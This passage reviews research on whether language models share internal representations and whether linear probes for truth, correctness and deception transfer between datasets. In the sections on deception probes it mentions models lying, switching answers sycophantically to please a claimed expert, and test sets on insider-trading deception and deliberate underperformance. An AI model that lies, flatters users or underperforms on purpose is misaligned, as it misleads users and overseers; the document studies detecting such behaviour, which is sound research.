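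The trend with capability also depends on scale. In the collection of one million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the finding of Gröger and colleagues concerns coarse categories and not fine local structure. They also tested 36 newer language models on the original 1,024 items. These partly continued the trend when capability was measured by predicting text or everyday situations, but not when it was measured by mathematics, science, general knowledge or logic.

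Neighbour agreement also has a flaw, as Koepke and colleagues point out. When they gave each image several captions, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.110 to 0.008, while CKA hardly changed. Captions of the same image take up places in each other's lists of neighbours, which lowers the score. Low agreement in a large collection therefore does not always mean that the models organise the world differently. The stronger evidence for a real difference is that cross-modal agreement on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words. By then it had reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with representational similarity analysis, which gives more weight to fine distinctions.

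### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian conclusion for another reason. CKA differs from neighbour agreement in two ways. It considers the whole collection, not just close neighbours, and it depends on numerical distances, not just on which inputs are linked. Either difference could explain why the two measures give different results.

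To separate them, You et al. needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour agreement across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

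They then made both measures sensitive to distance, by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance (it is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration). At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.39. At this setting, neighbour agreement kept 39% of its original value and the spanning-tree score 35%. At τ = 0.01 each kept about 6%. Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The more informative result is that the trend with capability flattened as well, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are linked, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

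The claim about distances is well supported and fits the earlier results. The claim about global structure is weaker, because many of a spanning tree's links are local. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links are nearest-neighbour links. The high correlation with neighbour agreement is therefore partly built into the measure. The study also uses the same 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse neighbourhoods applies to its trees as much as to the original neighbour lists.

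All three groups agree that separately trained vision and language models have more in common than chance would produce, that raw CKA is poor evidence of convergence, and that the models' exact distances do not match. They disagree about how fine the shared structure is. Gröger and colleagues argue that the models share local neighbourhoods, You and colleagues that they share links at every scale, and Koepke and colleagues that they share only broad categories. The results with millions of items support Koepke and colleagues, since neither of the other studies tested a collection of that size. Computing the spanning trees for a million items, with pairs of vision models as a control, would show whether the global links persist.

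For concept directions in language models, the same-modality controls matter more than the comparison with vision. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered the captions within an ImageNet category in nearly the same way, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models therefore share fine structure as well as coarse structure. But these models read the same captions and learned from overlapping web text, so the agreement could come from the captions' wording or the shared corpus. The result also covers only descriptions of photographs, and a concept such as truth or refusal might account for too little of the variance to affect the score.

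## Transfer of linear probes between datasets

Unlike CKA and neighbour agreement, a linear probe can pick up a concept that accounts for very little of the variance. To check whether a probe has found the concept, researchers usually train it on one dataset, A, and measure its AUROC on another, B, without retraining. Most of the evidence for and against a universal truth direction comes from such transfer tests.

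### The argument from successful transfer

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe trained on A ranks the examples in B correctly.
2. A and B have nothing in common that predicts the label, except the concept.
3. Therefore the probe reads the concept.

A transfer experiment shows only that a probe trained on dataset A works on dataset B. The claim that the datasets share nothing but the concept has to be justified by how they were built, and it is usually the weak point of the argument. For example, *Rift* (2026) reports a logistic-regression probe that separates a small language model's lies from its honest answers. The data covered 12 facts in each of three domains: geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one domain had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But the responses had the same surface structure in every domain, so changing the topic did not test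 whether the probe had learned that structure instead of deception, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

When a probe is trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, a property the datasets share, such as being in English, is a problem only if it predicts the label in the same direction in both. The best choice of B is therefore a dataset in which a rival explanation predicts the opposite result. For example, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect how likely the text is, but in Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, the true statements tended to be less likely text than the false ones. Success on B rules out that rival explanation, but not others that nobody has thought of.

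### Why failed transfer does not show that the concept is missing

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a general representation of the concept, because the probe can mix a general direction with others that work only on its training data.

Suppose a model's activation vectors have two entries. In every dataset, the first is 1 unit higher for true statements than for false ones. The second is 3 units higher when the things a statement names belong together, such as Paris and France. Belonging together makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one ("Paris is not in France") false, but it doesn't affect whether a sum is correct. Both entries also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements then points along (1, 3).

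| Dataset | Shift from false to true | AUROC of the affirmative probe, (1, 3) | AUROC of the general direction, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Sums | (1, 0) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Negated statements | (1, −3) | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The first entry of the model's representation tracks truth in all three datasets, but the affirmative probe gives it little weight because the second entry is more useful on the training data. The probe therefore makes it look as if the model barely represents the truth of sums and represents the truth of negated statements backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the second entry and produces the probe (1, 0), which also works on sums.

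Transfer can also fail because B contains no linear signal for the label. Researchers can check this by training a probe on B itself. If that probe also fails, the failed transfer is weak evidence about the probe from A. If it succeeds, B does contain a linear signal for the label, although that signal may be an artifact of B.

### Probes that reverse on negated statements

The dispute about truth directions began over negated statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect true statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes that did better, and suggested that the earlier classifiers had learned something that merely correlates with truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failures using two directions in the activations. True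 statements lie further along the first direction, g, than false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the order along the second, p, flips when the statement is negated.

Truth therefore shifts the activations by g + p in affirmative statements and by g − p in negated ones. If g and p are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, a probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + p. The gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is

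(g + p)·(g − p) = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖².

The probe transfers if g is longer than p, and reverses if p is longer than g.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that whether a truth probe transferred to negated statements depended on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones, and it became high only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction, which does not reverse, explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each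 explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. A researcher who chose the layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could easily have picked one where the probe gives reversed results on negated statements.

An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since both are far from chance. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to sentence polarity (whether the statement contains a negation). But every statement in the negated dataset contains "not", so polarity alone cannot separate the true ones from the false ones. More likely, the early layers represent whether the city belongs to the country, and later layers combine this with the "not".

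Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists the probe's accuracy as 7% in LLaMA-2-13B and 55% in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 0% for a classifier that sees only the words. The smaller model's probe therefore behaved almost as if it had learned the wording.

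Transfer also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. With such questions, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred to facts with an average AUROC of 0.96, but it transferred poorly without them.

Their harder tasks show why researchers should also train a probe on the target dataset. A probe trained to judge counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five cities, but a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The model therefore had a signal that the first probe missed. For sums with three operations, a probe trained on the task itself reached only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so there was little signal for a probe from another task to detect.

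### Different directions for different tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) makes the strongest case against a universal direction. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets: three of general knowledge questions, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. Probes transferred among the general knowledge datasets, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets.

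They also compared the probes' directions and called most pairs near-orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this is weak evidence for separate concepts. They then trained sparse probes, which use few entries of the activation vector, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different entries. This is also weak evidence, because the residual stream has no preferred axes and several entries can carry similar information.

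The tests on unseen tasks are more convincing. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six tasks' separate probes, fitted using labelled examples from the seventh, also did worse than that probe, so part of what predicts correctness on the seventh task lies outside the directions found for the others. A nonlinear probe with 16 specialised subnetworks did no better than a linear one on unseen tasks.

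These results concern errors in a model's own answers, which may differ from false statements in general. A wrong answer to a trivia question usually reflects a missing fact, while a wrong answer to a maths problem may come from a mistake several steps earlier. A model could have a general representation of truth for simple statements but no common signal for both kinds of error.

### Training on several datasets

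Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that training on several datasets can help on a new one. They used prewritten pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Their main training set was TruthfulQA, and they tested on questions about science (SciQ) and common sense (CommonsenseQA) and on a fact-checking dataset (FEVER). For joint training, they combined three datasets, excluding the one used for testing. The table gives some of their results, with the last two columns averaged over the three test sets.

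| Model | AUROC on TruthfulQA | New datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | New datasets, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05 from joint training. They were the smallest models in this comparison and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

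The gains fit the idea that a probe trained on one dataset mixes general and dataset-specific directions. In further support of this, transfer improved from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER when Cho and colleagues reduced Qwen2-7B's activations to the five dimensions that varied most with the TruthfulQA labels. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) likewise finds that a small subset of the training data's principal components transfers to new deception datasets almost as well as a probe trained on those datasets. The type of probe may also matter. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) shows that, in transfer between models, weakly regularised logistic regression amplifies low-variance directions and often does worse than a difference of means.

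However, the general signal may be the model's confidence in an answer rather than the answer's truth. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability of "yes". This probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On the first three, which are the test sets, a probe for confidence would therefore do about as well as a probe for truth. Training on the other datasets and testing on TruthfulQA would distinguish the two, but the reported averages do not include that test.

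The averages also leave out HaluEval, another set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, which is below chance. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98–0.99, and their direction was almost orthogonal to the TruthfulQA one (cosine 0.08). Cho and colleagues conclude that the models represent correctness on HaluEval, but in a different direction.

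The GPT-2 results suggest another explanation. Probes on this small model scored only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA, but 0.98 on HaluEval. GPT-2 is unlikely to be so much better at answering HaluEval's questions. The probes more likely detect how the hallucinated answers are written. If so, the high HaluEval scores are not evidence of a truth representation. The reversal would follow if some feature of the wording is associated with correct answers in TruthfulQA and wrong ones in HaluEval.

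### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from one that works in all domains to others that work in only one. If so, a probe trained on one dataset may find a mixture of these directions.

They tested this on true and false statements of five types:

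- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** judgements about whether an action is wrong.

Another language model wrote all the statements except the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset. It made false versions of its statements in several ways, such as adding "not" or changing a number. The researchers then removed ambiguous cases by hand.

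They also built two datasets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

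In the expectation-inverted dataset, the researchers instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, and the researchers labelled true ones as lies. The remaining three datasets were existing tests of deception that covered insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked on the other four and on some of the existing deception tests, but they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two new datasets of lies. A probe trained jointly on all the datasets did about as well on each of them as the best individual probes.

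The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the opposite of literal truth. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Since it had learned to call true statements lies, reversing its sign shows that it ranked literal truth correctly about 72% of the time. In the other direction, a perfect probe for literal truth would score 0 on the expectation-inverted data, and a perfect probe for whether a statement meets the user's expectation would score 1. The actual score of about 0.55 fits neither. The probes may mix the two, or the instruction to pretend may change how the model represents the statements.

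The failure on sycophantic lies is partly due to the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. In the base version of Llama-70B, probes trained on the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in other Llama models, but in two Qwen models it appeared only with stronger regularisation. A claim that a representation is universal should therefore state whether it covers both base and chat models.

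### Why Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one transfers to the other's dataset. Ordinary cosine similarity did so only moderately, with an R² of 0.56. Some pairs of probes had a cosine near zero even though they transferred almost perfectly, such as the definitional and empirical probes (0.99). Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted transfer much better, with an R² of 0.98. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

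cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ.

The difference between ordinary and Mahalanobis cosine matters because the data in this study had fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, which makes them look like opposites. But their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because the first axis determines nearly all the variation in both probes' scores.

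Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. If x is an activation vector from the test data, aᵀΣb is the covariance between the scores a·x and b·x. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If b is a nearly perfect probe trained on the test dataset, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with b's must also do well on that dataset.

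The relation is also nearly linear. If scores are normally distributed within each class, the classes are equally large, b has an AUROC of 0.998, and a contains no information about the label beyond what it shares with b, then correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give probe a an AUROC of 0.50, 0.63, 0.76, 0.90 and 1.00, respectively. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the probes trained on each test dataset were nearly perfect, so we would expect an R² close to 1.

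The measure is useful for diagnosis, but it isn't independent evidence about what the probes detect. It also requires a probe trained on the target dataset, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure transfer directly. Mainly, it shows that a low ordinary cosine does not establish that two concepts are separate. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from geometry, though not their finding that transfer failed. It also explains how TruthfulQA probes could score far below chance on HaluEval despite a cosine near zero, because two probes' scores can be strongly negatively correlated even when their weights are almost orthogonal.

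### One shared concept or several combined?

Ying and colleagues take the success of joint training as proof that domain-general truth directions exist. These directions do exist in the sense that one direction can classify every dataset, but that direction need not correspond to a single concept in the model.

Suppose ten datasets each have their own truth direction, all at right angles to one another, and the true and false statements in each dataset lie 6 standard deviations apart along its direction. A probe trained on one dataset is nearly perfect there and at chance on the other nine. A probe along the sum of the ten directions has an AUROC of 0.91 on every dataset, although no two datasets share a truth direction. On an eleventh dataset whose direction is at right angles to the other ten, that probe would be at chance.

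Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training can distinguish a shared concept from a combination of domain-specific directions. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain and tested it on new examples from the same domains, so either explanation could account for its success. Cho and colleagues left the test dataset out of training, and their gains are evidence that question-answering datasets share something, which could be truth or confidence. When Azizian and colleagues left out a task, performance dropped substantially. Overall, the evidence favours directions shared among similar domains over a single universal one.

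Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. They argue that this confirms orthogonality, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. Directions that point in opposing ways would interfere, but seven identical probes would also add up to a good one. We would therefore expect this result from either seven unrelated directions or a single shared one.

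A direction that works on all the datasets in Ying and colleagues' study might represent a broad concept of honesty in context, or it might combine separate signals. It cannot represent literal truth, because the expectation-inverted labels are reversed. It also cannot represent agreement with the user's expectations, because the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the sycophantic examples.

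Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments give more direct evidence of how the directions overlap. In the first experiment, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to get several general directions. The first general direction was 85–100% accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by some of the domains, about 20 directions in total, and trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes' directions worked well on their own domain and were near chance on the others. This shows that narrow directions exist, but it is weaker evidence for a general concept because the general directions again came from training on every domain.

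In the second experiment, the researchers erased all linear information about one truth type and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so they did not need the erased directions. But they now transferred to only some types, so the lost transfer must have depended on directions that the erased type shared. When the researchers fitted a model of the overlaps to these results, it gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to directions shared by all domains or specific to one.

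Steering experiments also point to a combination of general and domain-specific truth directions. Ying and colleagues added each kind of direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% (a log-ratio change of 0.05), and the general direction lowered them by about 7% (a change of −0.07). The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

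These effects are small, and the test favours the specific directions, most of which came from factual data. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may do badly because it includes a sycophancy component. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may find general directions that are sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

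### Transfer that works in only one direction

A probe trained on dataset A may work on dataset B even though a probe trained on B fails on A. Mahalanobis cosine similarity can account for this asymmetry because it uses the covariance of the target dataset, whereas ordinary cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that predict the number of tokens left in a model's response. It used two synthetic datasets, in which the model counts up or down, and five datasets of ordinary questions and problems. A transfer counted as a success if the probe's average error was smaller than the error from always guessing the target dataset's median. Probes trained on the ordinary datasets succeeded in 10 of 18 transfers to the counting datasets, but probes trained on the counting datasets failed in all 22 transfers to the ordinary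 ones.

Merzouk and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the narrow counting data. The length of a counting response depends only on the number in the prompt, so a probe trained on these responses can use any direction that correlates with that number. A probe trained on ordinary text must use a direction that predicts length across many kinds of prompt, and this direction often predicts length for counting prompts too. But part of the asymmetry may come from their measure. A probe with the right direction but the wrong scale would have a large error, even if it ranked the responses correctly.

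Probes for factual errors show the same pattern. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers transfer to short ones but not the reverse. One-way transfer suggests that the two datasets share a signal and that the narrower one lets a probe rely on a shortcut. Failure in both directions is more consistent with separate concepts, although two narrow datasets with different shortcuts would also produce it.

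### Removing cues from the training labels

If shortcuts cause the failures, removing them from the training data should improve transfer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using three small models' own answers to trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Each word followed correct and incorrect answers equally often, so an answer's length or style alone could no longer predict the label.

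The table compares this method with ordinary correct/incorrect labels in Gemma-2-2b-it, using nonlinear probes trained on TriviaQA.

| Test dataset | AUROC with ordinary labels | AUROC with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA (obscure topics) | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Balancing improved transfer in five of six cases across the three models. The improvement may not come from the labels alone, because the balanced probes also read the activations at a different token, the added word. Neither kind of probe reversed on HaluEval. Bhandari and colleagues used the models' own answers to HaluEval's questions, so this result fits the explanation that the reversal Cho and colleagues found came from how HaluEval's prepared answers are written.

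Balancing does not guarantee that the probes use the model's internal representation of correctness, although Bhandari and colleagues conclude that they must. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, a short answer followed by "True" and a long one followed by "False" would usually have the same label. A nonlinear probe could learn that combination without any information about correctness, while a linear probe could do so only if the model had already combined answer length with the word that follows. The linear probes are therefore better evidence for a shared signal, though the signal they show is weaker. The type of linear probe that did best on TriviaQA transferred above chance in all six cases, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.70.

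## Shared words and surface form

A probe can transfer between two datasets because the same words mark the positive class in both. The transfer accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is the set of words in a text, shows how well a method can transfer through shared words without detecting the concept.

### A classifier that transfers without the concept

Suppose a team trains a classifier to detect harmful requests, using four questions about phones. The harmful ones are "How can I secretly read my wife's messages?" and "How can I secretly track someone's phone?" The harmless ones are "How can I back up my messages?" and "How can I track my phone?" Each word's weight is the share of harmful questions that contain it minus the share of harmless ones that do. "Secretly" gets a weight of 1, "wife's" and "someone's" get 0.5, and "my" gets −0.5. A new question's score is the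 sum of its words' weights, with 0 for unseen words. The team then tests the classifier on questions about money.

| Test question | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How can I secretly copy someone's card? | Yes | 1.5 |
| How can I secretly empty my uncle's account? | Yes | 0.5 |
| How can I close my account? | No | −0.5 |
| How can I replace my card? | No | −0.5 |

The classifier has an AUROC of 1 on a topic that was not in its training data. But "How can I secretly plan my wife's party?" scores 1, while "How can I empty my uncle's account?" scores −0.5.

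A linear probe on a language model's activations could work the same way, because the activations carry information about the words in the text. The result would then replicate across models, since any competent model represents the word "secretly". It would also hold after translation into Spanish, where "en secreto" would mark the harmful questions in both datasets. Agreement across models and languages is therefore not evidence against this explanation.

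### How much word choice matters

Word identity strongly influences activations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 and other language models, neuron activations are more similar for the same word used with two different meanings than for two synonyms. Using this similarity to measure shared meaning would therefore rank the pairs in the wrong order.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, checked whether shared wording could explain the transfer of grammaticality probes. In each of 25 models, they computed a difference-of-means direction from each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Accuracy was higher when two datasets shared more words or had sentences of similar length. After a regression removed these effects, average accuracy was still well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes at the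 token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing yet to detect, did no better than the shuffled-label probes.

The regression may still miss a shortcut, because it counted all the words two datasets share, whether or not they predict the label. The phone and money questions share six words. Without "secretly", they would still share five, but the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.75.

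Another control tests whether a probe has memorised individual words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes one for word classes such as nouns and verbs, which assigns each distinct word a random class and retrains the probe. A probe that only memorises words will fit the random classes as well as the real ones. If it fits the real ones better, it is using something that words of the same class share, but this could be a spelling pattern such as the ending "-ly".

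### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A more general control is a wording-only baseline, a classifier that uses the text but not the model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes probes that sort questions into six levels of cognitive complexity. Chance is 16.7%, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 73%. A probe with 75% accuracy on these questions would be only two percentage points better than the word-count classifier, despite being far above chance.

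Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* turns this comparison into a scale. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, I the full input, and O a limited description of the input, such as its word counts. The floor is the best score that anyone could achieve from O alone. For numerical targets, it is

F = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

the share of the variance in T that O explains, also called R². The ceiling C is the same expression with I in place of O. The model computes its activations from the input, so no probe can exceed the ceiling. The gap C − F is the headroom, and a probe with score R recovers the share

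U = (R − F) / (C − F)

of it. A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the limited description, and a U of 1 means that it extracts everything the input reveals about the target.

Headroom can differ between datasets, which affects how we should interpret a failed transfer. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then tested them on studies with noisier measurements. The R² of a probe for one of the quantities they needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the target, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² is not evidence that the representation broke down.

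For language models, the ceiling is usually unknown, because predicting a city's location or a statement's truth requires knowledge that the probe's training data do not contain. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The estimated floor may be too low, which would inflate U, because a better text classifier might find cues that the baseline missed. U is therefore approximate for language models.

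### Which published claims survive

Garg computed wording-only baselines for four well-known probing studies. The table shows some of the results, with R² for places and dates and accuracy for everything else.

| What the probe predicts | Baseline | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
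| Release dates of songs, films and books (Llama-2-70B) | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Othello board, as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, as mine or theirs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| User's age group (Llama-2-Chat-13B) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender (Llama-2-Chat-13B) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The baseline for places uses only short letter sequences from each name. Spelling alone explains much of the variation in where places are in the world, but the probe explains a good deal more. For places in New York City, the probe explains almost nothing beyond the baseline, perhaps because many of the names include a borough or a number. The probe's result there is therefore no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

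The Othello model learned to predict legal moves in a board game where players flip each other's discs. A linear probe that classifies discs as black or white scores below a baseline that uses who placed each disc and ignores all flips, so the probe need not have detected any flips. A linear probe that classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, detects nearly all of them. The claim that the model represents the board holds up, but it depends on how the researcher labels the discs.

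The user probes are no more accurate than a baseline that uses only the wording, because other chatbots wrote the conversations to fit a given age or gender. When Garg trained the baseline on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy dropped to 88% for age and 76% for gender, so part of the cue was GPT-3.5's writing style. The models may still represent their users' attributes, but testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

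In Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, whether surface wording can explain a probe's success depends on whether the probe has to transfer to another dataset. The baseline scores 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller, because the wording of the numbers is enough to determine whether the statement is true. A probe's success within either dataset is therefore weak evidence of a truth representation. The baseline is at chance on the city statements.

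To study transfer, Garg trained each baseline on the same source data as the published probe and tested it on the same target. The baseline trained on the two number datasets scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the probes in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B both scored 0.97. The baseline trained on affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.50 on negated translations, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. In both transfers, the probes must rely on something that word and letter counts do not capture.

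A probe may detect how likely a text is rather than whether it is true. Comparing the probe with a baseline trained only on the dataset's text cannot rule this out, because that baseline has no information about which words, such as "Paris" and "France", often occur together in other text. The baseline's failure to transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary is also unsurprising, because the two datasets have few words in common.

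When trained on affirmative city statements and tested on negated ones, the baseline scored 0.35, while the probes scored 0.75 in the 13B model and 0.37 in the 70B model. The negated dataset repeats each city and country with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a baseline that memorises the pairs mislabels the negated statements. The 70B probe scored about the same, but it uses a difference of means, which is poorly suited to memorising pairs. It may instead be ignoring the "not", as probes on early layers seemed to do in Poulis and colleagues' experiments. When a baseline falls this far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of computing U.

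### Misleading cues and invented words

A researcher can also write test items in which the obvious words point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this with probes that predict what a user's request requires. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. In one item, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is already in the request.

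| Method | All three labels correct, ordinary requests | All three labels correct, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes lost 30 to 35 percentage points on the misleading requests, so they probably relied on surface cues too, but they stayed well ahead of the baselines. Some of that lead may come from the language model's larger vocabulary. The word-count baseline was trained on 1,600 requests and cannot recognise a synonym that did not appear in them, whereas a language model can. A probe could therefore beat the baseline just by detecting more cue words with similar meanings.

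A probe could predict the label for changing the world from the verbs in a request, because Choo and colleagues assigned that label strictly according to those verbs. Llama's probe was 97% accurate on the misleading requests aimed at this label, but only 73% and 67% on those aimed at the other two. The choice of requests may also favour the probes. One language model wrote the misleading requests and another screened them by predicting their labels, which probably removed requests that language models tend to mislabel.

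In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested whether probes follow the evidence in a prompt or familiar associations. They trained probes on causal questions whose answers agree with common sense, then tested them on 80 questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes were at least 97% accurate in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35–53% of the time. A probe that relied on the usual association between smoking and cancer would have failed.

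Causal vocabulary didn't explain the result either. After Ding and Zhang removed the causal verbs, the probe still accepted all 20 true causal links. It also rejected all 20 false ones when the text contained "a causes b" but the evidence contradicted it. With only 20 items per test, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%. Replacing the names of the cause and effect with placeholders did not make paired questions harder to separate.

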